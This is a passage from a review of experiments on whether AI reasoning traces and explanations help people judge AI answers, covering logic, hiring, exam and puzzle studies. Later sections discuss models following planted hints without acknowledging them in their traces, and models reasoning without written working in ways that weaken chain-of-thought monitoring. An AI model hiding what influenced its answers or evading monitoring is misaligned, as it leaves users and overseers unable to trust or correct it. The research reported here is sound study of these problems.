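Someone who rejects the AI's wrong exit still has three others to choose from, so reducing overreliance does not guarantee that more people find the right one. Overall accuracy did rise in the largest mazes when people saw highlighted paths, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

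Mazes are also a favourable case for explanations. Before using them, the same researchers ran two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the AI highlighted its answer in the text. They expected explanations to be more useful with five paragraphs than with one, but stopped both studies early because the effect did not seem large. They attribute this to five paragraphs still being easy to skim, which is plausible because many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text.

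But the account becomes hard to disprove if every failure can be attributed to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too difficult. The maze experiments are more convincing because the researchers recorded most of their predictions beforehand. Some turned out to be wrong, such as the prediction that highlighted paths would reduce overreliance in medium mazes. A stronger test on ordinary questions would be to first measure the effort of solving and checking each one, and then predict which explanations will help.

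The account may also explain why the apartment formula helped so little. The formula made the model's arithmetic easy to follow without making it easier to find out what an apartment was worth.

### Which results hold for language models

Bansal's main result has held up in two of the language-model studies already described, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* and the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is an exception, at least by participants' own ratings of their reliance.

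Irons and colleagues also found some support for the effort account, because showing people only the relevant paragraphs of an article made checking quicker. Their study only partly repeats the maze experiments, because they did not vary how hard the claims themselves were or how much a right answer was worth.

It is less clear whether the apartment result applies to reasoning traces. A long trace could distract a reader from an unusual fact, as the price formula seems to have done, but it could also mention the fact. A language model can state in its first sentence that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, which the formula could not do.

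## Experiments that vary how much of a language model's reasoning is shown

Readers can learn about an unusual fact from a reasoning trace only if they read far enough to reach it, so the amount of text may matter as well as its content. Since 2024, a few experiments have varied how much reasoning people see. People generally trusted or followed the AI more when they saw some of its reasoning. The effect of showing more is less clear, and people did worse in the one experiment that showed them full traces.

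### Ten logic problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people in the United States to solve ten multiple-choice logic problems, like those in the American law school admission test, next to a chat window with an AI. One group saw only the AI's answers, a second also saw reasoning summaries, and a third saw full reasoning traces. Participants had to send the AI at least one message about each problem and could then ask it anything else. The researchers picked problems on which the AI was right half the time, so someone who always copied it would score about 5 out of 10.

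| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Fernandes and colleagues predicted that showing people either a summary or a full trace of the AI's reasoning would raise their scores, but neither did. People who saw summaries scored about the same as people who saw only answers, while people who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more than the answer-only group did, and they rated the experience as more interesting and exciting.

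Every group thought it had solved about eight problems, but the group shown full traces solved the fewest, so it was the most overconfident. Participants also gave a confidence figure for each answer. The Brier scores for these figures averaged 0.29 with answers alone, 0.30 with summaries and 0.34 with full traces. Someone who put 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, which is better than all three averages.

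Overall workload scores did not differ significantly, so reading full traces did not seem to feel like harder work. Within those scores, frustration averaged 38 with answers alone and 29 or 30 with either kind of reasoning, while physical demand was higher with reasoning, which is odd for a reading task. By contrast, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) found that people rated traces from DeepSeek's R1 model as far more mentally demanding than summaries.

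The ratings were probably flat partly because many people did not read the traces closely. When participants described how they had used the AI, 35% of the full-trace group said they had mostly taken answers from it. Another 10% found the traces a burden. One of them called the responses "so incredibly long" that reading them thoroughly would take too much time, and another asked the AI to "dumb it down". Only 21% said they worked out their own answer first, then compared it with the AI's. In the summary group, 28% mostly took answers and 29% compared, but differences this small could be due to chance.

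Surveying users about trust, enjoyment and workload would not have revealed that full traces went with lower scores. Asking them how carefully they think would not have helped either. People who rated themselves higher on planning, monitoring and evaluating their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

### A different model and a hidden answer

The full-trace group's lower scores may not be due to length, because that group also used a different model. OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5's full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for two of the groups and gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, for the full traces. They chose problems on which the two models had the same score, so the models' answers to the problems were equally accurate. But participants could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5, generally the stronger model, may have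 given better replies.

The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer, which appeared automatically for the other groups. Fernandes and colleagues hoped that the button would encourage people to think for themselves first. If it did, full traces may be more harmful than they look. But the button could also have lowered scores. Participants could move on without pressing it, and anyone who did had to work out the AI's answer from a trace that might consider several options before settling on one.

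The scores also combine the problems the AI got right with those it got wrong. If people accepted all of its right answers, the answer-only group corrected 1.18 of the AI's 5 errors (about 24%) and the full-trace group corrected 0.46 (about 9%). That would suggest the traces made wrong answers more persuasive. But the full-trace group may instead have rejected some right answers because the traces confused them, which would look more like overload.

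Fernandes and colleagues present their result as evidence against the effort account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, which they read as predicting that long, effortful explanations reduce overreliance. That reading seems backwards, because the account predicts less overreliance only when checking gets easier. If checking a trace takes almost as much work as solving the problem, the account predicts that people will keep accepting the answer, as many participants apparently did.

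The comparison between summaries and answers alone is better controlled, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. Summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale and left scores unchanged. Other explanations of logic problems may improve scores. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found 72.5% accuracy with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its answers alone, with 20 participants in each group.

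### Hiring with information the AI lacked

The loan applicant may know something that her assistant doesn't, for example that she paid off another debt last week. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people neglect this kind of knowledge. Their 752 participants played hiring managers. They had ten past hiring decisions to learn from, and they saw each candidate's education and experience rated from 1 to 5. They decided whether to hire the candidate, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Each correct decision earned them 7.5 cents.

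After the first 20 candidates, participants also saw a third rating, for personality fit. The formula that the researchers used to generate the correct decisions gave this rating the most weight, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. The AI did not have this rating, and participants knew that, so they had good reason to overrule the AI more often for the last 20 candidates.

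| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the first 20 to the last 20 (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups overruled the AI more often once they had the extra rating, but people who saw its reasoning did so less often than those who didn't. The difference was about four percentage points, or less than one candidate in 20 per person. The length of the reasoning, brief or extensive, had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI.

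Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning led participants to rely less on what they knew. The agreement figures support this better than the accuracy figures do. The gain in accuracy is the difference between the two halves of the experiment, and showing reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the AI was a good idea. That improvement makes the gain smaller even if people do equally well in the second half. The fall in the gain from 18.2 to 15.0 therefore probably overstates how much seeing the reasoning reduced accuracy in the second half, when participants knew more than the AI.

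Both the "extensive" and the brief reasoning that participants saw were also closer to a summary than to a full trace. The researchers had a language model rewrite the raw reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as three short paragraphs, each giving a reason for the final decision. The brief version gave only one reason. In the paper's example, the extensive version is roughly 175 words long and argues only for the recommendation, while the brief version is roughly 60 words long.

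A raw trace might have been more useful in one respect. Two of the ten past candidates had identical ratings for education and experience, but only one got the job. A trace that mentioned this conflict could have reminded participants that the AI's data was missing something important.

To make sure people read the reasoning, Chen and colleagues displayed it word by word and did not let participants decide until it had all appeared. But the words appeared at 20 per second, several times faster than most people read, so participants may have read very little. At that speed, one example text would take about three seconds to appear and the other about nine.

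### More words, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely an AI's answers were to be correct. In the experiment that varied length, 179 participants each saw 40 questions. Two groups had multiple-choice exam questions, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and a third had trivia questions, with answers from a version of GPT-4o. Most participants knew little about the exam subjects, which ranged from high-school to professional level.

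The researchers varied how sure the AI said it was and how much explanation it gave. The shortest responses had a median of nine words and gave no explanation, for example "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had a median of 64 to 115. Each participant saw a mixture of lengths.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an AI's answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To measure this, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and there was moderate statistical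 evidence of no real difference between the two.

The models' explanations left out useful information about how likely the answers were to be right. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and by the same measure these probabilities separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People separated right from wrong answers 65% to 69% of the time with these responses, compared with 59% or 60% with ordinary explanations in a separate experiment. A few words about uncertainty therefore seem to have helped people more than a hundred words of explanation, though the improvement may be smaller in practice because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high probability that worked best.

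This did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also had to answer themselves, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

Steyvers and colleagues think people treated length as a sign of quality, as in older research on persuasion. This is plausible, but the longer explanations also differed in content. One physics question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together (the correct answer is their velocity). The long, unsure explanation raised a doubt about this answer and then returned to it. The short, unsure one contradicted itself within two sentences by ending with a different answer, which would lower people's confidence in the AI regardless of length.

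### A possible middle length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, mostly professionals, to judge whether GPT-5's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. In seven of the responses, the researchers had left the reasoning intact but made the conclusion wrong. Participants caught an estimated 25% of the errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones, a pattern that resembles the inverted U from research on information overload.

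The evidence for a best length is weak. The researchers sorted the responses into three groups by word count afterwards, instead of writing each response at three lengths. Each estimate therefore rests on only a few wrong responses, and the mistakes in the medium ones may just have been more obvious. The margins of error are also wide, running from 36% to 71% for medium responses and from 17% to 49% for long ones. The longest response had only 150 words, so the results are weak evidence about traces that run to several pages.

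### Why length mattered in some experiments and not in others

| Experiment | Amounts compared | Several lengths per person? | Some reasoning instead of none | More reasoning instead of less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Answer, summary, full trace | No | More trust, same score | Same trust, lower score |
| Chen and colleagues | None, about 60 words, about 175 words | No | More agreement | No detectable change in agreement |
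| Steyvers and colleagues | 9, 24–34 and 64–115 words | Yes | More confidence in the AI | More confidence, but no better at spotting errors |
| Friedman and colleagues | 42 to 150 words | Yes | Not tested | Most errors caught at medium length |

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, extra length made people more confident, but in the other two experiments it did not increase agreement with the hiring AI or trust in the logic AI. One reason may be that Steyvers's participants each saw explanations of different lengths, so a short one could seem inadequate after a long one. Participants in the other two experiments each saw only one format, so they could not make that comparison. Regular users of an assistant see answers of many lengths, so Steyvers's design is closer to ordinary use in this respect.

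The range of lengths also matters. The brief hiring explanation was about as long as PaLM 2's long ones. If most of the persuasive effect comes from the first reason, Chen and colleagues were adding text when it could make little further difference. Their results fit this, since agreement in the second half rose by 4 points with the first reason and by only 0.4 points with the next two.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of explanations while keeping their length roughly constant. They asked 320 people to predict strangers' incomes or whether students would pass a course, and showed them GPT-4o's predictions. Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations led people to follow the AI more, both when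 it was right and when it was wrong, but no style made a meaningful difference to accuracy.

Participants' prior knowledge could be another factor. In the 1985 study by Wood and colleagues, length mainly persuaded students who knew little about the subject. Many of the people who answered exam questions for Steyvers and colleagues also knew little about the subject. The hiring managers had past cases to study and made their own decision before they saw the AI's, so they had less need to judge its reasoning by appearance.

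The experiments also measured different things. Someone whose confidence in the AI rises from 80% to 85% will usually make the same decision, so a small effect of length could show up in confidence ratings but not in agreement.

The forced wait in the hiring experiment is a less convincing explanation. If the text went by too fast to read, the content of the second and third reasons could not have persuaded anyone. But participants could still see that there was more text, which would be enough for them to treat length as a sign of quality.

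None of this explains why scores fell with full traces. Possible causes include their length, the change of model, the hidden answer and the rough style of raw reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues suggest comparing one model's full traces with summaries of the same traces, and testing the effect of the button separately. Such an experiment should also report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, to show whether people with full traces miss more of its mistakes or reject more of its correct answers.

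## Whether people understand what a reasoning trace tells them

In the logic experiment, people may have done worse with full traces because they misunderstood them. A reader can get lost in a trace, or can follow every sentence and still be wrong about which ones led to the answer. Shorter, tidier text seems to make a trace easier to follow. Identifying what produced the answer is much harder, and even a careful reader may not be able to do it from the text.

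### Following the text

Bhambri and colleagues showed 100 people in the United States short lists of facts about a person, a question about when things happened, and an AI's answer. Each person also saw one of four kinds of text explaining the answer: the raw trace from DeepSeek's R1 model, a summary of that trace in under 100 words, a post-hoc explanation, or a verified trace that a program put together from the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and the post-hoc explanation. Participants read five examples and gave ratings from 1 to 5.

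| | R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Verified trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The raw trace came last on all of these. Each group had only 25 people, and the difference in mental demand was statistically significant only between the raw and verified traces. The differences in effort and frustration were significant for all three comparisons.

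Bhambri and colleagues trained four small language models on each kind of text. R1's traces, which people found hard to read, produced the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The verified traces, which people found easiest to follow, were among the worst for training. A developer who trains models only to get answers right therefore has little reason to expect readable traces, and Bhambri and colleagues recommend producing explanations for users separately.

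These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the reasoning, since nobody had to answer a question about it. Bhambri and colleagues also counted "fits the facts given" as a measure of faithfulness, but a post-hoc explanation can fit the facts without reflecting what produced the answer.

Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that raw traces were long and repetitive, and had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the text corrected itself or branched off. They also focused on different parts of the traces. One checked whether the opening plan was reasonable, another went straight to the key assumptions, and a third looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself.

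Fernandes and colleagues found no such difference in workload, probably because their question covered more than the trace. In Bhambri's study, the whole task was to read and judge the text, so a question about how demanding the task was effectively measured the trace. Fernandes's participants answered after ten logic problems, which are tiring with or without a trace. A trace that nobody reads could therefore get terrible ratings in a study like Bhambri's without affecting workload ratings in one like Fernandes's.

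### Which sentence led to which

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which earlier sentence in a reasoning trace had caused a later one, a question with a right answer. The traces came from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3, which had written them for 15 easy school maths problems.

One problem is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose the earlier sentence without which the model would have written something different:

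| Option | Earlier sentence in the trace |
| --- | --- |
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" |
| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." |

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice. Deleting C changes the start of the model's next sentence to "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B makes no real difference, probably because the model can still get the 60 metres from the problem.

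To find the right answers, Levy and colleagues deleted one sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again with randomness turned off. Another language model scored how similar the old and new versions were. Each question had one sentence that mattered and three that did not. As a hint, participants saw how the new version began.

The 80 participants, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. Participants did no better if they had a science or technical background, were familiar with reasoning traces, or spent longer on a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same option, but that option was right on only 40% of those questions.

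People scored 38% on DeepSeek's traces and 21% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. These scores and the high level of agreement suggest that people applied a shared idea of how reasoning works and often chose the wrong sentence as a result.

The test is demanding, though, and measures something narrower than the paper's title suggests. Deleting a sentence may change what the model writes next without changing its final answer. In a question about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" made the model multiply by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4, which gives the same result. Someone who picks B in the sprint question is right that B supports the later sentence, and wrong only about what made the model write it. So the result is good evidence that readers can't reconstruct how a trace was produced, but it doesn't show that they can't tell a good argument from a bad one.

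### Which steps changed the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid part of this problem by measuring each step's effect on the final answer. They cut a trace off at a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same answer as the original. Then

advantage of a step = chance of reaching that answer just after the step − chance just before it

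In a trace for a competition geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and later "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". The two steps look about equally important, but the first made no difference to the chance of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

Steps like that are rare. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps from one small model met that threshold.

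They then tested whether language models, not people, could pick out these steps from the text. Without special training, the best model did better than chance but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allowed. Training on measured examples helped, mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained models ranked highest were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a right answer.

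The turning points were easier to find in wrong answers, which is some help to someone looking for mistakes. Du and colleagues suspect this is partly because wrong answers often appeared suddenly at the very end, which makes the last step an easy guess. The traces also came from small models, and the problems were all maths. Still, if a language model trained to find the important steps struggles to do so, an ordinary user seems unlikely to do much better by reading.

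A step can be useful even if its advantage is zero. If a model works out a sum correctly on every attempt, the step containing the sum has zero advantage, even though the answer depends on it. The measure picks out steps whose outcome was uncertain, but a reader may also want to know about the routine ones.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

Both experiments looked at sentences in the trace, but a trace can also be unfaithful by leaving out something that affected the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2025. According to Du and colleagues' summary of this line of work, models often followed the hint without mentioning it.

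*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a large test in which misleading hints influenced 10,506 answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer. It acknowledged the hint only in the answer in 0.5% of cases, in neither place in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. Someone who read the whole trace could have found out about the hint in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who read only the answer.

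That is one of the better arguments for showing people traces, or at least for keeping such admissions in summaries. The argument depends on users reading far enough to find the admission and realising that it matters. The results also varied a lot between models and types of hint, so the overall figures are a poor guide to any one assistant.

Even a trace that mentions the hint may mislead users about how the model reached its answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a hint that the person describing the dilemma had done nothing wrong. The hint raised the share of answers siding with that person from 37% to 95%. With the hint, the share of traces containing any step that made much difference to the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. The other 85% may still have read like someone weighing up a dilemma.

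Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about six minutes.

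OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps to the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Models that predict text better are also better at this kind of reasoning, so OpenAI expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

Both organisations mainly want to catch AI agents that misbehave, but the finding matters for ordinary users too. Du and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer right. A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without any working probably doesn't need several pages to decide whether the loan applicant should write to the credit bureau or the bank first. Its trace might still be accurate, but the model could have reached the same answer without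 it.

### What a lay reader can use a trace for

For someone without technical training, a trace is more useful as a list of things to check than as a record of how the AI reached its answer. For example, one question in the loan applicant's trace is whether the refusal letter lists her other debts as a second reason, and she can check this by reading the letter.

She would have less reason to assume that the advice depended on the 30-day reporting rule just because the trace mentions it, or that nothing else affected the advice just because the trace mentions nothing else. If she had begun by saying that the bank was obviously in the wrong, her opinion could have influenced the answer as the planted hints did, and the trace might not show it.

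She can test this by asking again in a new conversation and leaving her opinion out. This is a rough version of Levy and Du's method of changing one thing and seeing what happens. She should try it a few times, because a model's answers can vary even when the question stays the same. This would probably tell her more than rereading the trace, since Levy's participants did no better on questions they spent longer on.

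### How much people read

Researchers usually show participants the reasoning text directly. Fernandes and colleagues note that ChatGPT typically keeps its reasoning in a drop-down panel that users can choose to open, and that their experiment did not include this panel. No AI company appears to have published figures on how often people open these panels, so Kilpatrick's "very few" is still the best public indication. Users also differ on how much seeing the reasoning matters. One participant in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) called it "so important", while others did not think it was necessary.

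Studies of other AI text suggest that many people would read little of a reasoning trace. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, then saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation of which facts about the student had counted for or against it. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. People spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of all cases.

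Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it means people are least likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

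People also tend to read the beginning and skip the rest. According to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews*, the typical user scrolled through only 30% of the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. Gaze and mouse data in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) show that people pay most attention to the early part of a chatbot's response. If people read traces the same way, they will miss corrections that the model makes near the end.

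Asking people what they think of an explanation can't replace observing how they read it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, how doctors rated explanations was unrelated to how often they looked at them.

Eye-tracking can also show whether an explanation makes people look at the evidence more or less. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, people interpreted chest X-rays with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, those who had explanations they could check against the X-ray spent longer looking at it, and looked back and forth between it and the AI's output more often.

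*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found the opposite. When explanations were added to an AI's advice, people looked more at the advice, and the share of their gaze on the shift plan itself fell from 71% to 64%. The researchers took this to mean that people had less need to check the plan by hand. It could also mean that people checked it less than they should have, and eye movements alone can't show which is true.

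## Whether explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes

In 2026, three teams tested explanations from language models and measured how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Their results seem to conflict, partly because one paper's conclusions don't match its own figures.

### Exam problems too hard for the reader

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. The participants, high-school graduates recruited online, each judged answers from DeepSeek's R1 model to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

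One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of it in under 250 words, an argument that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the last two after R1 had answered. Each group had about 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
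| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, are "persuasive but not informative" because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. That description does partly fit the one-sided arguments.

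The paper also describes two-sided explanations as the only display that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But the summaries also had both effects, by smaller amounts.

The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only answers, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. The other two groups were in between, so every kind of explanation reduced false trust. The paper's introduction, however, says that traces and one-sided arguments increased it.

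d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It was about 0.57 with traces, 0.54 with two-sided explanations and 0.16 with answers alone, so traces and two-sided explanations helped about equally. People who saw two-sided explanations accepted both right and wrong answers about seven percentage points less often than people who saw traces.

Which display is better therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment half the answers were wrong, so two-sided explanations do less harm than traces if accepting a wrong answer is slightly worse than rejecting a right one. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, accepting a wrong answer would have to be about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one for two-sided explanations to do less harm.

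### Seven answers out of 96

All of these differences are small for the size of the study, though the one between two-sided and one-sided explanations was statistically significant (p = .017). The two-sided group accepted 45 of the 96 wrong answers it saw, and the answer-only group accepted 52 of 96. That difference was not significant (p = .156) and could easily be due to chance.

People shown two-sided explanations also judged more answers correctly overall than people shown only the answers (p = .032). But people shown traces did just as well, so this result doesn't favor two-sided explanations over traces.

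The sample is also too small to show that traces are harmless. The 95% confidence interval for how often people with traces accept wrong answers runs from 44% to 63%, so traces could have a fairly large effect in either direction.

Participants' own knowledge also seemed to matter. On problems they said they could not solve, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with no explanation and 58.9% with a trace. On problems they said they could solve immediately, they did better with no explanation (80%) than with a trace (63.6%). Few answers fell into the second category, but the result resembles Zhu's finding that mathematically able students gained nothing from explanations.

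### When a trace does not help

After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. A model other than R1 wrote the one-sided arguments, so the explanations people rated highest had the least connection to how R1 reached its answers.

These ratings also suggest how traces helped. Working back from the published percentages gives the following counts.

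| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace that people found helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Trace that people did not find helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |
| Two-sided explanation that people found helpful | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 |
| Two-sided explanation that people did not find helpful | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. They were much better at telling right from wrong answers when they didn't find the trace helpful. One possible reason is that R1's traces are more confused when it is failing, and readers took the confusion as a warning. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

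Two-sided explanations show the opposite pattern, which is a better argument for them than the one in the paper. People who found them helpful accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, while people who didn't find them helpful were close to guessing.

If people catch mistakes by noticing confusion in the trace, this may become harder as models improve. Zhu and colleagues compared seven language models and found that the more accurate models' explanations tended to be less useful for judging answers. The problem was mostly with wrong answers, which AI readers found harder to recognise when they came from a stronger model. Summarising the trace can also remove signs of confusion.

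The paper prints only one two-sided explanation in full, for an integral that R1 had solved correctly. The reasons against the answer are all mistakes someone could make on such a problem, such as forgetting to halve a result or getting a sign wrong, but R1's answer contains none of them. Warnings like these can make readers more cautious without helping them identify which answers are wrong.

### Picture puzzles and verbal logic

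Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*, meaning that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without reliably making them more accurate. They later retitled it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which suits the results better because explanations helped a great deal in one of the two tasks.

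In the first task, students had to find the missing panel that completed a pattern in a three-by-three grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either written or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

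Two larger experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. One used the picture puzzles, and the other used law-school questions in verbal logic. Every student with AI help saw six right answers and four wrong ones. These experiments could measure error recovery because students had to choose an answer themselves, whereas Palod's participants only had to accept or reject one.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Error recovery | Problems solved |
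| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picture puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Verbal logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Verbal logic | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Verbal logic | Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Verbal logic | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

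On the puzzles, students who saw only the AI's answer solved 53.5%, so explanations made little difference to the overall score. But students recovered from the AI's errors less than half as often with explanations as with probabilities. The first version of the paper cited this as evidence that explanations suppress people's ability to recover from such errors. The current version reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

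Another reason for caution about the recovery figures is that the two groups had to correct different models' mistakes on different puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose each group's puzzles separately so that the model supplying the answers would get six right. The students with explanations had to correct Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mistakes, while those with probabilities had to correct a specialised image model's. One model's mistakes may have been easier to correct.

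Recovery was also likely to be low because the puzzles were hard. Students with no AI solved only 24.6% of them. By Fok and Weld's formula, someone with that ability who always knew when the AI was wrong would score about 70%. No group came close to this, but a simple rule scored 69.5% when applied afterwards to the answers of students who had seen probabilities. The rule was to use the AI's answer when the AI's first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise to keep the student's answer.

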